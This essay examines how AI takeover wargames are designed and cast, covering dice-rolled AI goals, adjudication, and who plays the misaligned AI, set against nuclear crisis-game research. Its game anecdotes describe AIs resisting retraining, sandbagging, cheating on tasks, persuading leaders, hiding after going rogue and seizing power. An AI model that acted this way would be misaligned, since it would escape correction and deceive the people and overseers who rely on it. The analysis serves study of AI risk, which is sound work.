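Historians can't say how good the player was, because nobody recorded his name and no records of the game survive. Sending the island's bombers against an approaching fleet was a fairly obvious move. The account of Ugaki's ruling comes from one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and wrote about the game after the war. He said Ugaki often set aside the umpires' decisions and every operation went through without difficulty. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in their history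 of the battle, call the rehearsal "four days of scripted silliness". But researchers have shown that Fuchida was wrong about other events, including how close the Japanese carriers were to launching their own attack when the dive bombers arrived. He was also writing for readers who blamed their wartime leaders. The rehearsal illustrates well how an adjudicator can cancel a Red success, but it is poor evidence that the game predicted Japan's defeat.

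### What one Red victory can show

A Red victory is most useful when people can check the weakness it exposes without replaying the game. In 1905 Major General J.M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The navy had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Anyone could check the shortage by counting the ships, and it did not depend on the German player's skill.

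Van Riper's attack can be partly checked in the same way. Engineers can calculate how many missiles a fleet can stop at once, as the retired officer's recount roughly did, but not whether a real commander would hide his preparations so well or dare to strike first. One win in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from 2.5 to 100 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That range applies only to Van Riper playing against the same Blue team under the same rules, and a less experienced enemy might never attempt the attack.

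The real enemy may also do better than Red. Van Riper had a few weeks, whereas a government can have several staffs look for weaknesses for years. If ten planners worked independently and each had a 10 percent chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one would find it is 65 percent. It is therefore little reassurance if a Red player finds nothing in an afternoon, and the same applies to someone playing a misaligned AI.

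The famous cases also cannot show how often Red teams are right. People remember the Midway and SIGMA games because later events resembled them. They are likely to forget a game in which Red found a devastating attack that no enemy ever tried. To estimate how easily others would find a weakness, an organiser would have to give many Red players the same starting position, keep Blue and the rulings as constant as possible, and count how many players find it. The result would still apply only to people like those players.

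For many decisions she doesn't need that number. If a repair costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of the attack is above one in a thousand, so a single convincing demonstration may be enough to justify it. Giving up a strategy can cost far more than a repair, and officials asked to do it will want to know whether Red won through insight, a generous ruling or Blue's carelessness. The organisers can answer only if they write down what Red tried, what they forbade and every ruling they changed.

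## Who plays the misaligned AI, and how much does that decide?

The specialists whom RAND cast as Soviet leaders could study decades of Soviet speeches and decisions. Someone who plays a superhuman AI has nothing comparable to study and must invent much of its character and all of its plans. The AI Futures Project assigns that role to a player. Accounts of its exercise describe endings that depended on the AI's first dice roll, on how the player interpreted the result, and on how much the facilitator let a plan devised by a human achieve.

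### Goals by dice

The exercise begins just before AI progress becomes very fast. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's invitation to a game in Munich, quotes the project's description of the opening, in which it is April 2027, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. In Montréal, each half-hour turn covers one to three months. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays every role not assigned to a player and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

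The AI's player starts by rolling dice for the AI's values, which can be friendly, misaligned or mixed. Adler, who wrote in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025 about an afternoon playing the AI, rolled mixed values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. In each round it became more capable, including at training AI systems more powerful than itself.

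That goal leaves the player a lot to decide. If nobody threatens the AI, it could behave well for the whole game, and the other players might never learn that anything was wrong. The player must also decide what counts as survival. One player might accept retraining as a kind of education, while another would treat it as death and resist the company's first attempt to fix a fault. Both would be following the same dice result, but only the player who resists would cause a crisis in the early rounds.

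Outsiders know little about the odds in the roll for the AI's goals. When the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one volunteer said that the AI 2027 summary contains "precious little mechanical information". The invitations to Munich and Montréal don't mention the roll.

Those odds can decide how a game ends. In *AI #92* (2024), Mowshowitz describes playing the head of OpenAI in an early version of the exercise at a conference. His company put only moderate effort into alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend), because he thought the real company would do the same. When players tried to raise safety concerns with the president, she was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work. They survived anyway, which Mowshowitz credits to the opening roll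 that had given the AIs something close to true morality as their goal. He thinks the game would have ended badly with misaligned AIs. Someone who heard only that humanity paused AI and survived would wrongly credit the pause.

### An invented series of games

A made-up example shows how much the dice and the player can each change a game's results. Suppose the dice give the AI misaligned goals half the time, and humans lose 80 percent of games with a misaligned AI and 10 percent of games with an aligned one. Overall they lose 45 percent, which is half of 80 plus half of 10. The table shows what happens when the organiser changes one or two of these numbers.

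| Change | Chance of misaligned goals | Humans lose if AI is misaligned | Humans lose if AI is aligned | Humans lose overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Worse odds on the dice | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| Weaker AI player | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Worse odds and a weaker player | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Aligned AI that alarms everyone | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The loss rate ranges from 30 to 66 percent with the same human players making the same decisions. Raising the chance of rolling a misaligned AI from 50 to 80 percent adds 21 percentage points to the loss rate when the strong player plays the AI, but only 12 when the weak one does.

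Very different games can produce almost the same overall win rate for the AI player. A strong player beats the humans 45 percent of the time when the dice give the AI an even chance of being misaligned, and a weak player beats them 42 percent of the time when that chance is higher. An organiser who looked only at those overall rates would need more than 4,000 runs of each game to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards. If she recorded the dice results and compared only the games with a misaligned AI, about 40 with each player would be enough to distinguish the strong player's 80 percent win rate from the weak player's 50 percent.

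In the AI Futures Project's own games, too, the designers chose odds that partly determine how often the AI turns out to be misaligned, so that frequency is not independent evidence of how hard alignment is.

### The same goal, different AIs

A dice result may be only a sentence or two long, and players have turned such results into very different AIs. The evidence is anecdotes that participants posted online, most of them brief. Adler and Mowshowitz say who played the AI in their games, but the participants who posted shorter anecdotes don't. The account of Optimal China omits names under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what happened but not reveal who was involved. When the AI's player isn't identified, outsiders can't ask them for an explanation. The anecdotes show that a player can play the AI in a particular way, but not how often players do.

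In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to build far more capable successors because they doubted that they could control them. An AI with its own goals has the same reason as its makers to fear a smarter system with different goals. But it may also face the same pressure to build one, because a rival company's AI may go ahead if it refuses. Its training may also have favoured convenient beliefs, such as confidence that it can keep its successor loyal. An AI only slightly smarter than people might even be right, if it has solved a problem that they could not. But more capable AIs should be better at judging the danger and at reaching agreements with each other, so they might race less than humans do.

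Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to control a smarter system, which no game can test. The AI's player assumes an answer, perhaps without noticing. Someone who works in AI safety may well think control is very hard and give the AI the same opinion, which slows the race and gives the humans time. A more optimistic player with the same goals might start building the successor in the first round. The brief could remove this difference by stating how likely the AI thinks it is to keep control of its successor.

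In another game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, its player announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The other Western players were horrified because they assumed the AI was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

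An observer who left before that explanation would probably have recorded a game about a hostile AI. The announcement was honest, but the other players couldn't tell a well-meant refusal from a dangerous one, and people might well have the same difficulty with a real system. We can't tell from this game whether a real aligned AI would hold back in this way, since a different player might have demonstrated all of the AI's abilities and asked the government to prepare for them.

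Loyalty is just as open to interpretation. In one game, an American AI was loyal to its specification, the document in which its developer sets out how it should behave. After the Trump administration took over the company, the AI refused to do further work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One participant thought the game was unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values, combining loyalty to the specification with a short-sighted tendency to cheat for rewards.

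In Optimal China, where a worried Chinese government lost to the AIs, the AI also cared about following a specification, and the group used OpenAI's as a reference. The AI put principles such as human rights first and the operator's standing instructions second. During a power struggle at an American company, this gave a great deal of power to whoever physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions, whereas another loyal AI withheld its work from leaders it distrusted.

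Many of Daniel Kokotajlo's games end with one person taking over the world, according to the description of his podcast interview *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025). This is much easier when the AI's player has it obey whoever operates it than when the player has it stop work if it distrusts its leaders. Anyone who counts such endings should therefore report how the AI's player interpreted loyalty.

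The player may also decide how far the world's AIs act together. Rival companies' AIs run on different computers with different instructions, but if one person plays them all, they can cooperate without real negotiation. The player in Optimal China, though, made AIs with different instructions fight each other. Someone involved in that game defended modelling only a few factions. The leading company's AIs made up about 20 percent of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half later, and the five largest factions controlled roughly 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people.

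The Munich game listed separate roles for a leading AI model and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem". If different people play those roles, they have to find out whether they can trust each other, which makes a joint takeover harder. Dividing the AIs between players therefore gives a better test of whether AIs would cooperate against humans. However, the players are still people, and real copies of one model may predict each other much more easily.

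### Playing something smarter than oneself

Adler pointed out the basic difficulty with his role: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought his plans were probably all worse than those a real one could devise. The player also has less time to plan. If a half-hour turn covers a 30-day month, an AI that thought no faster than a person but never slept would have 1,440 times as long to plan as its player. In Munich, where ten minutes stood for a month, it would have 4,320 times as long. A company would also run many copies of the AI at once.

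The adjudicator has to compensate for the gap between the player's abilities and the AI's by granting successes that the player can't earn. Suppose the player announces that the AI persuades the president to dismiss the company's safety team. Nobody at the table can produce a superhuman argument, so the adjudicator has to judge whether one exists and whether it would persuade this president. If she says yes, the result mainly reflects her beliefs about superhuman persuasion. She can use dice to express her uncertainty, but she still has to choose the odds.

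The participant who described Optimal China thought that AIs could take over by persuasion before they were superhuman at it, partly because every important person would need an AI adviser by then. The participant thought persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous, because people under its influence might rewrite its specification to match the AI's own values. But the participant also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

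Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then read every signal from its listener, rehearse the conversation with simulated people, and avoid emotional mistakes. This is a good reason to expect AIs to surpass human persuaders eventually, but it doesn't show when that will happen or how much easier it would be to persuade someone who has good reasons to refuse. Mowshowitz found that when superhuman persuasion appeared had a big effect on how the game went. One of his readers liked the idea of rolling dice for such assumptions, which would at least stop the adjudicator from changing her view halfway through a game.

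An adjudicator can also grant the AI player too little, especially if that player never thinks of the right move. One reader of AI 2027 asked why its fictional AI let its developers restrict it without a fight after they caught it, and suggested several precautions that a very capable system might have taken. A member of the project replied that none of these had come up in its wargames, "perhaps" because the players lacked imagination. He thought some of the precautions were riskier than the reader did, but called the objection the best the team had received so far.

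If a strategy never appears in the games, that is therefore weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't use it. In a later scenario, which its writer developed with the project's team, the same fictional AI resists, and the story ends with a treaty that divides resources between humans and AIs. The comparison shows how much a single decision by the AI can change the story, although it isn't a clean test of the AI's behaviour because the writer also gave the leading company two strong competitors and made alignment slightly easier.

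Sometimes the AI doesn't have to make the decisive move. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a game in Washington, D.C., in which an AI conspicuously went rogue and the humans took a few months to shut down AI systems around the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that they had lost, because the AI would probably find some way to expand its power, perhaps one no human would think of.

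They may have been right, but the ending depended on what they believed an AI with very few computers could do while the whole world searched for it. A group that thought such an AI would need large data centres to become dangerous could have declared victory from the same position. The humans had also shut down every AI that might have helped them find or fight the rogue one. An organiser could make the ending more informative by deciding before play how quickly a hidden AI can gain resources and what would count as catching it.

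The adjudicator's workload makes careful rulings less likely. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies but felt that the results of both games depended on how much time the game master had for quick rulings. The designer suggests keeping the AI's current abilities secret from the other players. That would be realistic, but the other players couldn't challenge an implausible ruling until the debrief.

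Other findings hardly depend on superhuman ability. Mowshowitz concluded that if AIs appeared helpful and aligned, leaders would all hand decisions to them without any manipulation, because each leader would expect to lose to rivals who did so. An ordinary person can play a helpful adviser convincingly, and the adjudicator doesn't have to grant the AI any superhuman abilities. It is still uncertain whether real leaders would feel the same pressure, but evidence from business and government can help answer this.

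### Other ways to cast the AI

Organisers have several alternatives to having a single player roll dice for the AI's goals, and they can combine these approaches. For example, a team could roll dice for its goal, or a language model could advise a human player.

| Who or what acts for the AI | Competence | Goals | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | Knows many theories of how an AI might take over | May lean towards the power-seeking AI of those theories | Can follow one plan throughout |
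| Facilitator | Almost unlimited, since the same person rules on success | May suit the lesson of the game | Differs between facilitators |
| Team of three | More ideas and more time for negotiation | Members may interpret the brief differently | Depends on how well they coordinate |
| Online crowd | Many ideas at once, of uneven quality | May drift towards whatever the crowd enjoys | Probably low |
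| Language model | Can process far more text than a person in one turn | Its training may conflict with the brief | Organisers can repeat the same prompt, but answers may vary |
| Dice with no player | A number in the rules | Safe or unsafe | The rule is the same in every game |

A safety researcher is an obvious choice because the role requires some idea of what an AI might attempt. But if the researcher and the facilitator have read the same theories, the researcher will try moves that the facilitator already finds plausible. At Mowshowitz's conference, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, played the AIs in one copy of the game. In the other, they were played by a man named Anton, who Mowshowitz says disagrees strongly with most people at such events. That variety is useful, but the two games also had different human players, so comparing their endings couldn't isolate the effect of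 who played the AIs.

A smaller test would need only one move. An organiser could stop a game after the second round, give 20 people the AI's goal and private information, and ask each of them what the AI should do next. Half could come from AI safety and half from software security or business. If nearly everyone chose the same move, the choice of player would matter little at that point. If half chose to cooperate and half to attack, the game's ending might depend on who played the AI.

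When the facilitator plays the AI, nobody can check its power, because she knows every player's secrets, chooses the AI's move and then rules on whether it works. This can suit a class that needs to see a particular danger, but it makes the result almost useless as evidence about whether humans could stop an AI. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announces a role-playing game that reverses these roles. The players jointly act as a misaligned AI, and the game master runs the human world around them. Several people therefore plan for the AI, while one busy person decides how vigilant the humans are. One of the game's creators says the team optimised it almost entirely for fun, so its players' successes shouldn't count as forecasts.

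A larger group could reduce the ceiling problem. The Endgame used a team of three, though its players disagreed about what sort of AI they faced. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes letting an online audience play the AI, since many people working together could take in more than the human players can. A crowd might find a weakness that one person would miss, but it would struggle to keep a secret and could easily choose the most entertaining suggestion over the one that best fits the AI's goal. A small panel could choose among the crowd's suggestions, but that would bring the panel's own view of AI back into the game.

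The AI Futures Project's proposal for an online game would have language models play the characters that humans don't, removing the need for a facilitator. There is some evidence that a model can sustain an adversary's role. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, evaluated an off-the-shelf AI system as Russia in an Arctic crisis game with NATO defence attachés. The system put coherent and realistic pressure on the human side, but its "highly rationalized" behaviour could understate the role of leaders' psychology and political volatility. That weakness may matter less when a model plays an AI, which has no political career. But a model that plays a coherent strategist may also portray the misaligned AI as more rational than a real one would be.

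Using dice instead of a player, as Intelligence Rising does, avoids most of these difficulties, because every group faces the same rule and the designers can publish the odds. Dice suit a game about whether companies will take a known risk, but not one about how humans would deal with an AI that has already gone wrong.

### Writing the brief from real behaviour

An organiser could also base the AI's brief on how real systems behave. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* argues that some current AI agents already go rogue but aren't capable enough to stop people from unplugging them. The post also criticises people who find it reassuring when AIs lie, cheat or steal only about 1 percent of the time.

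Suppose, as an invented example, that tests found a company's AI taking forbidden shortcuts in 1 percent of its tasks, and the organiser told the AI's player to take them at about that rate. If the chance is separate for each task, the AI has a 39 percent chance of cheating at least once in 50 tasks and a 95 percent chance in 300. A company that gives its AI thousands of tasks should therefore expect some cheating, and the game could focus on whether anyone notices and what they do about it.

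A cheating rate can't replace the roll for the AI's goals, because a 1 percent cheating rate doesn't mean a 1 percent chance that an AI would try to take over. A system may cheat to complete a task without any longer-term plan, while the misaligned AI in a crisis game usually has an aim that lasts for years. Tests for power-seeking or persuasion would bear more directly on a takeover, but the participant who described Optimal China knew of no good ones, because it is hard to build environments for them.

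The brief could also allow for an AI that is less consistent than a human conspirator. It might have no secret long-term plan, but say when asked that an action would be harmful and then take that action to finish a task. The brief would have to specify separately what the AI says about its conduct and what it does while working on a task. The company's player might interview the AI, receive sincere-sounding answers and approve the release. Or the AI might misbehave so openly in the first round that the humans stop it long before a patient conspirator would have acted.

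Good test results are also hard to interpret. If a newer model misbehaves less often than its predecessor, it may have become less willing to misbehave, or it may have recognised the test. An organiser who assumed the first would write a brief for a safer AI, while one who suspected the second would write a brief for an AI that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, an organiser could use the measured behaviour for the opening round and roll dice, at published odds, to decide which is true in the game. A second roll could decide whether the AI's more capable successors keep the same tendencies, since tests of today's models can't show whether they will.

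## Does it matter whether the players are officials, experts or students?

Even when dice decide what a misaligned AI wants, people play the president, ministers and chief executive who must deal with it. Organisers usually want real officials in these roles but often settle for analysts or students. Nobody seems to have tested how much difference this makes in an AI game, so the best evidence comes from nuclear crisis games and political surveys. They suggest that seniority matters less than many organisers assume. The one large exception is that American officials in the Cold War were much slower to use nuclear weapons in games than students were.

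The argument for using officials is that they know things a written brief can't convey. A former deputy national security adviser knows which options never reach the president, which lawyers will object and how long it takes to move a ship. She also brings her old habits, such as asking for more intelligence before deciding anything. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames to political scientists partly because elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than the usual survey respondents do. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomes their article but thinks it is still a leap to assume players would behave like policymakers with real cities and millions of lives at stake.

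Officials are also scarce, busy and guarded. An official may not want to show a room of strangers what her government would do in a crisis, or to admit that her own department's plan would fail. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, set their crisis game between two invented countries, partly so that current and former officials wouldn't worry about giving away secrets. That made it easier for officials to play freely, but it also left them less use for what they knew about real countries. (In the survey afterwards, 59 percent of players said they had thought of a real country anyway.)

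### The officials who held back

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Senior officials took part, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. Players cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, lack of military need in nine and damage to reputation in eight. They raised moral objections in three games and worry about setting a precedent in one.

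Pauly also compared these officials with Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, and found the officials much more cautious. Ludvik criticizes the article on several points but considers this finding solid.

It is less clear that the officials' experience explains their caution. They were decades older than the students, and age alone may account for the difference. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, asked 208 people to advise a leader through a fictional crisis. Respondents aged 30 or over had about two-thirds lower odds of recommending a nuclear strike than younger ones, after controlling for sex, education, politics and knowledge of the subject. The scenarios may also have differed. Ludvik points out that the published material describes one of Pauly's games only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary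 in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, hardly anyone would have launched a nuclear strike, whatever their rank.

The records of elite games are better evidence of how cautiously officials act than of their reasons. Ludvik would question about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of what players said. Officials were also speaking in front of colleagues while somebody took notes. A general who found a nuclear strike abhorrent might well have said that it wouldn't work, because other generals respect that argument. Similarly, an AI executive who privately fears her company's product might talk about legal liability instead when she plays in a game.

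### Hundreds of players, very different results

Reddie and Goldblum also ran a much larger test with SIGNAL, an online board game in which three players each run an imaginary country. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players score points over five rounds for building towns and bases, collecting resources and holding territory. The data cover 425 games and 1,275 players, who came from a campus laboratory, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach.

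The study tested whether low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, but the researchers also recorded who the players were. Games with more players who had a degree, a background in national security or knowledge of nuclear issues differed only negligibly from games with fewer such players.

That is weak evidence about officials, because someone who once worked in national security and now does paid tasks online may never have attended a cabinet meeting. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for players with a national security background runs from 30 percent lower to 62 percent higher odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon, so the data can't rule out an effect in either direction that would matter to an organiser.

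Schneider and colleagues recruited a more senior group. Their 580 players formed 115 teams at 11 locations, including the US Naval War College, Harvard and an online version. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as a national security cabinet for about three hours. In the first scenario, a neighbouring state stirs up an uprising and claims a border region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces.

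No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. By contrast, Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games, or about 63 percent excluding the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

The more senior players may not be the reason for the difference, because almost everything else about the two games differed too. SIGNAL players acted alone, competed for points and played nuclear weapons as cards. In the cabinet game, players had to persuade their colleagues, and one reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of the executive for wanting to use the arsenal. The cabinet teams also had no live opponent to provoke them. No trait that Reddie and Goldblum measured comes close to explaining a gap of this size, so the design of the two games probably accounts for much of it. Experts and students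 both played the cabinet game, so it could show whether they played differently, but Schneider and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### Different attitudes, similar reactions

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on members of a political elite, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. This gave him 162 comparisons of how strongly the two groups reacted to a change in the question or scenario. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the reactions differed significantly in only 19 of the 162 (12 percent) after a correction for the large number of tests.

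Officials and students can react similarly to a change in a game and still go to war at very different rates. If a hotline between the two governments cut the share of games ending in war from 20 to 10 percent among officials and from 50 to 40 percent among students, its effect would be 10 percentage points in both groups, but the students' results would greatly overstate how often officials go to war. Students may therefore be good enough for testing whether a hotline helps, but a poor choice for estimating how often an AI crisis ends in war.

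Guntermann and Lenz also found a weakness in the 12 percent figure. Most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, and two groups that don't respond will look alike. The groups differed in 43 percent of the 28 treatments that clearly moved the public, and in 63 percent of the 30 that clearly moved the elites. Those percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because selecting the experiments with the biggest effect on one group also selects those where it differed from the other by chance. The true figure for experiments that have an effect may lie between 12 and 63 percent, a range too wide to help an organiser much in deciding whom to invite.

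The same difficulty affects a series of crisis games on military AI that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. If it had no observable effect on students either, that would not show that students are good substitutes for officials.

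Kertzer also compared the foreign policy views of 5,741 members of the elite and 20,479 members of the public in American surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views, where 1 would be a perfect match, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the apparent gap thus comes from who joins the elite rather than from what they learn there.

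*Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that elites' class and demographic biases shape their arguments and lower the value of their expertise. That may be fair for opinions about trade or foreign aid, but it doesn't follow for a crisis game, where a player also needs to know what her office can do in the time available. Experience doesn't seem to make people more public-spirited, however, so an organiser who chooses politicians for their restraint may not get it. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram found all the groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

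### Confidence, sex and politics

Some personal traits may matter more than professional rank. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Dominic Johnson and colleagues as evidence that overconfidence does more than fear to start wars. Before playing a crisis game, people predicted where they would rank among 200 players. Those who started wars had put themselves at about 60th on average, and those who avoided war at about 75th. Both groups were overconfident, since the average player must finish around 100th. The players with the highest expectations tended to get the worst results.

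Men were more overconfident than women. Within each sex, testosterone in players' saliva was unrelated to how well they expected to do. In later work on a crisis game, some of the same researchers found that men attacked much more often than women and also lost more often. Higher testosterone was associated with more aggression in that game, but men have about five times as much testosterone as women, so the researchers couldn't separate the hormone's effect from those of other differences between the sexes.

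SIGNAL's results suggest the same. Among players with nuclear weapons, women's odds of using them first were 28 percent lower than men's. If a man had a 40 percent chance of using them first, an otherwise similar woman would have had about a 32 percent chance. But having more women in a game made no clear difference to whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

Results on politics are less consistent. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) linked both confidence and conservatism to aggression in simulated crises. In Reddie and Goldblum's survey, moderates and conservatives were more likely than liberals to recommend a nuclear strike. Yet in SIGNAL games with more moderates and conservatives, players used the most powerful weapons less. Perhaps people who favour a strike in a survey become more careful when another player can retaliate, but chance is also a reasonable explanation. The researchers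 ran 30 tests, covering six traits in each of five overlapping analyses of the game. Three passed the usual significance threshold, when about one or two would be expected to by chance.

The sex difference is the most believable of these results because more than one research programme found it, but it describes the men and women who volunteer for crisis games. Only 27 percent of the players in the cyber and nuclear game were women, and a woman who signs up for a nuclear war simulation may not be typical of women in general or of women in government. An organiser who runs one game with eight men and another with a mixed group should at least report the make-up of each group, because that alone could explain a difference in aggression.

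### Officials playing themselves

Proud Prophet is the best-known game in which senior officials played their own roles. The Pentagon ran it in secret in June 1983, and the players included Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Little about the game is public because the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report.

The more dramatic details come mainly from Paul Bracken, a strategist at Yale. In his account, limited nuclear strikes failed to make the other side back down, and the war escalated until half a billion people had died. He also credits the game with persuading the Reagan administration to drop its talk of limited nuclear war.

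That may be right, but a change of tone after a game doesn't show that the game caused it. Ronald Reagan was horrified by nuclear weapons long before 1983, and his administration also faced mass protests and a frightened Soviet leadership. A memo or diary entry in which Weinberger tied a particular decision to the game would be much better evidence. American planners also did not give up on limited nuclear use permanently. Reddie and Goldblum note that the government announced a new low-yield warhead in 2018.

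Weinberger's participation made the game more likely to affect policy, since he could act the next morning on what he had learned. It did less for the game's accuracy. He could show how an American defense secretary might respond to a Soviet strike, but someone else had to decide what Moscow would do, and the escalation depended on both.

Playing a game can also influence how officials later do their jobs. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had played in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling only months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis he remarked on "how realistic Schelling's games are", according to Ludvik. His comment is good evidence that the games felt real to him but weaker evidence that they predicted anything, because someone who has just rehearsed a crisis may interpret the next one in light of the rehearsal, and may even act the same way.

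Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, complains that senior civilians seldom take part and that colonels often stand in for them. A colonel knows what she would recommend to the defense secretary but has to guess what the secretary would accept. When a report describes the players as "officials", it helps to check whether they played their own jobs or their bosses'.

### When every seat shares a belief

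AI games draw their players from a narrower pool than most of these studies do. Many of Intelligence Rising's players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. People in AI safety circles often disagree, but many have read the same scenarios and expect companies to race, governments to be slow and advanced AI to be hard to control.

The closest historical parallel is the nuclear games played at RAND in the 1950s, in which, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), mathematicians were quick to launch and social scientists held back. Both groups were highly educated and worked for the same organisation, so describing the players only as "RAND experts" would have hidden the relevant difference between them. The two groups' games may also have differed in design, which makes it hard to say how much the players' training affected the results.

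A shared belief distorts the result more than one eccentric player does, because it affects every role at once. Suppose a game ends in an AI takeover only if four things happen: the company hides a warning, the government fails to notice, the AI's player tries to seize power, and the adjudicator rules that the attempt works. If each has a 60 percent chance, the game ends in a takeover 13 percent of the time. Replacing one player with someone who makes her step 85 percent likely raises that to 18 percent. If everyone, including the adjudicator, shares a belief that makes each step 85 percent likely, it rises to 52 percent. This can happen without anyone exaggerating or steering the story, if each person plays a little closer to what they all expect.

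Repeating the game with more people from the same circle won't reveal the problem. Suppose shared beliefs produce a correlation of 0.2 between the results of any two runs. For estimating what players in general would do, 30 such runs give about as much information as four or five independent ones. Even a thousand runs would give no more information than five independent ones, because all the players would still come from the same circle. A report that something happened in almost every game can therefore be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

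The cyber and nuclear game shows how players can bring their own beliefs into a game. The organisers told some teams that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without that ability included it in their plans anyway, and many built the whole plan around it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that these players were relying on their own beliefs about what cyberattacks can do. The teams had played at different places over several years, so readers could easily mistake their agreement for a finding about cyber weapons.

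The AI safety community may still be right. If companies would hide warnings, players who expect this will portray the companies accurately. But then the support for that conclusion comes from the players' knowledge, and the number of games adds little to it.

Organisers could learn more by running the same game with groups with little in common, such as insurers, naval officers, trade union officials and AI safety researchers, after giving them all the same lesson on the technology. Keeping the groups apart at first would be better than putting one outsider in each game, since a lone outsider often defers to people who seem to know the subject. The adjudicators should also come from different backgrounds. If the naval officers and the safety researchers both lose control of the AI for similar reasons, that result deserves more weight than another ten losses by safety researchers. If only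 the researchers lose control, the debriefs should show which assumption the officers didn't share.

### Who could play a laboratory chief or a Chinese official?

These two roles are among the hardest to cast in an AI game, and very few people have done either job. A serving head of an AI laboratory would know the job best but would have a strong reason to look responsible in front of regulators and rivals. Someone who recently left a senior post at a laboratory can speak more freely, though people who resigned in protest may portray their old boss as more reckless than he is, and people who still own shares may do the opposite. Former executives from drug companies or airlines know what it is like to hold back a profitable product over a safety doubt. They don't know the AI industry, but a technical adviser can explain what a test result means.

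Organisers could sensibly have a critic and a loyalist play the same laboratory chief in separate copies of the game. If both make the same decision, the casting probably matters little, but if they differ, organisers shouldn't report either decision as what "the companies" would do.

A serving official would be hard to recruit for the Chinese seat and would probably repeat the government's public position. Retired diplomats and Chinese academics are more realistic candidates. People from rival nuclear states will sometimes play a crisis game together, as Schneider and colleagues showed when they ran a session in Thailand at the end of an unofficial dialogue between Indian and Pakistani experts. An invented setting may help, as it did for the officials in their study. Chinese participants might still worry about their careers and relatives, so organisers would need to promise that nobody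 will publish who said what.

Western specialists on Chinese politics are easier to recruit and are free to portray Beijing unflatteringly. An ordinary American is a riskier choice. In the cyber and nuclear game, Americans in particular struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region unless it had strategic value, and they seized on a port that the briefing booklet barely mentioned. Someone who thinks that way could badly misjudge how a Chinese leader sees Taiwan.

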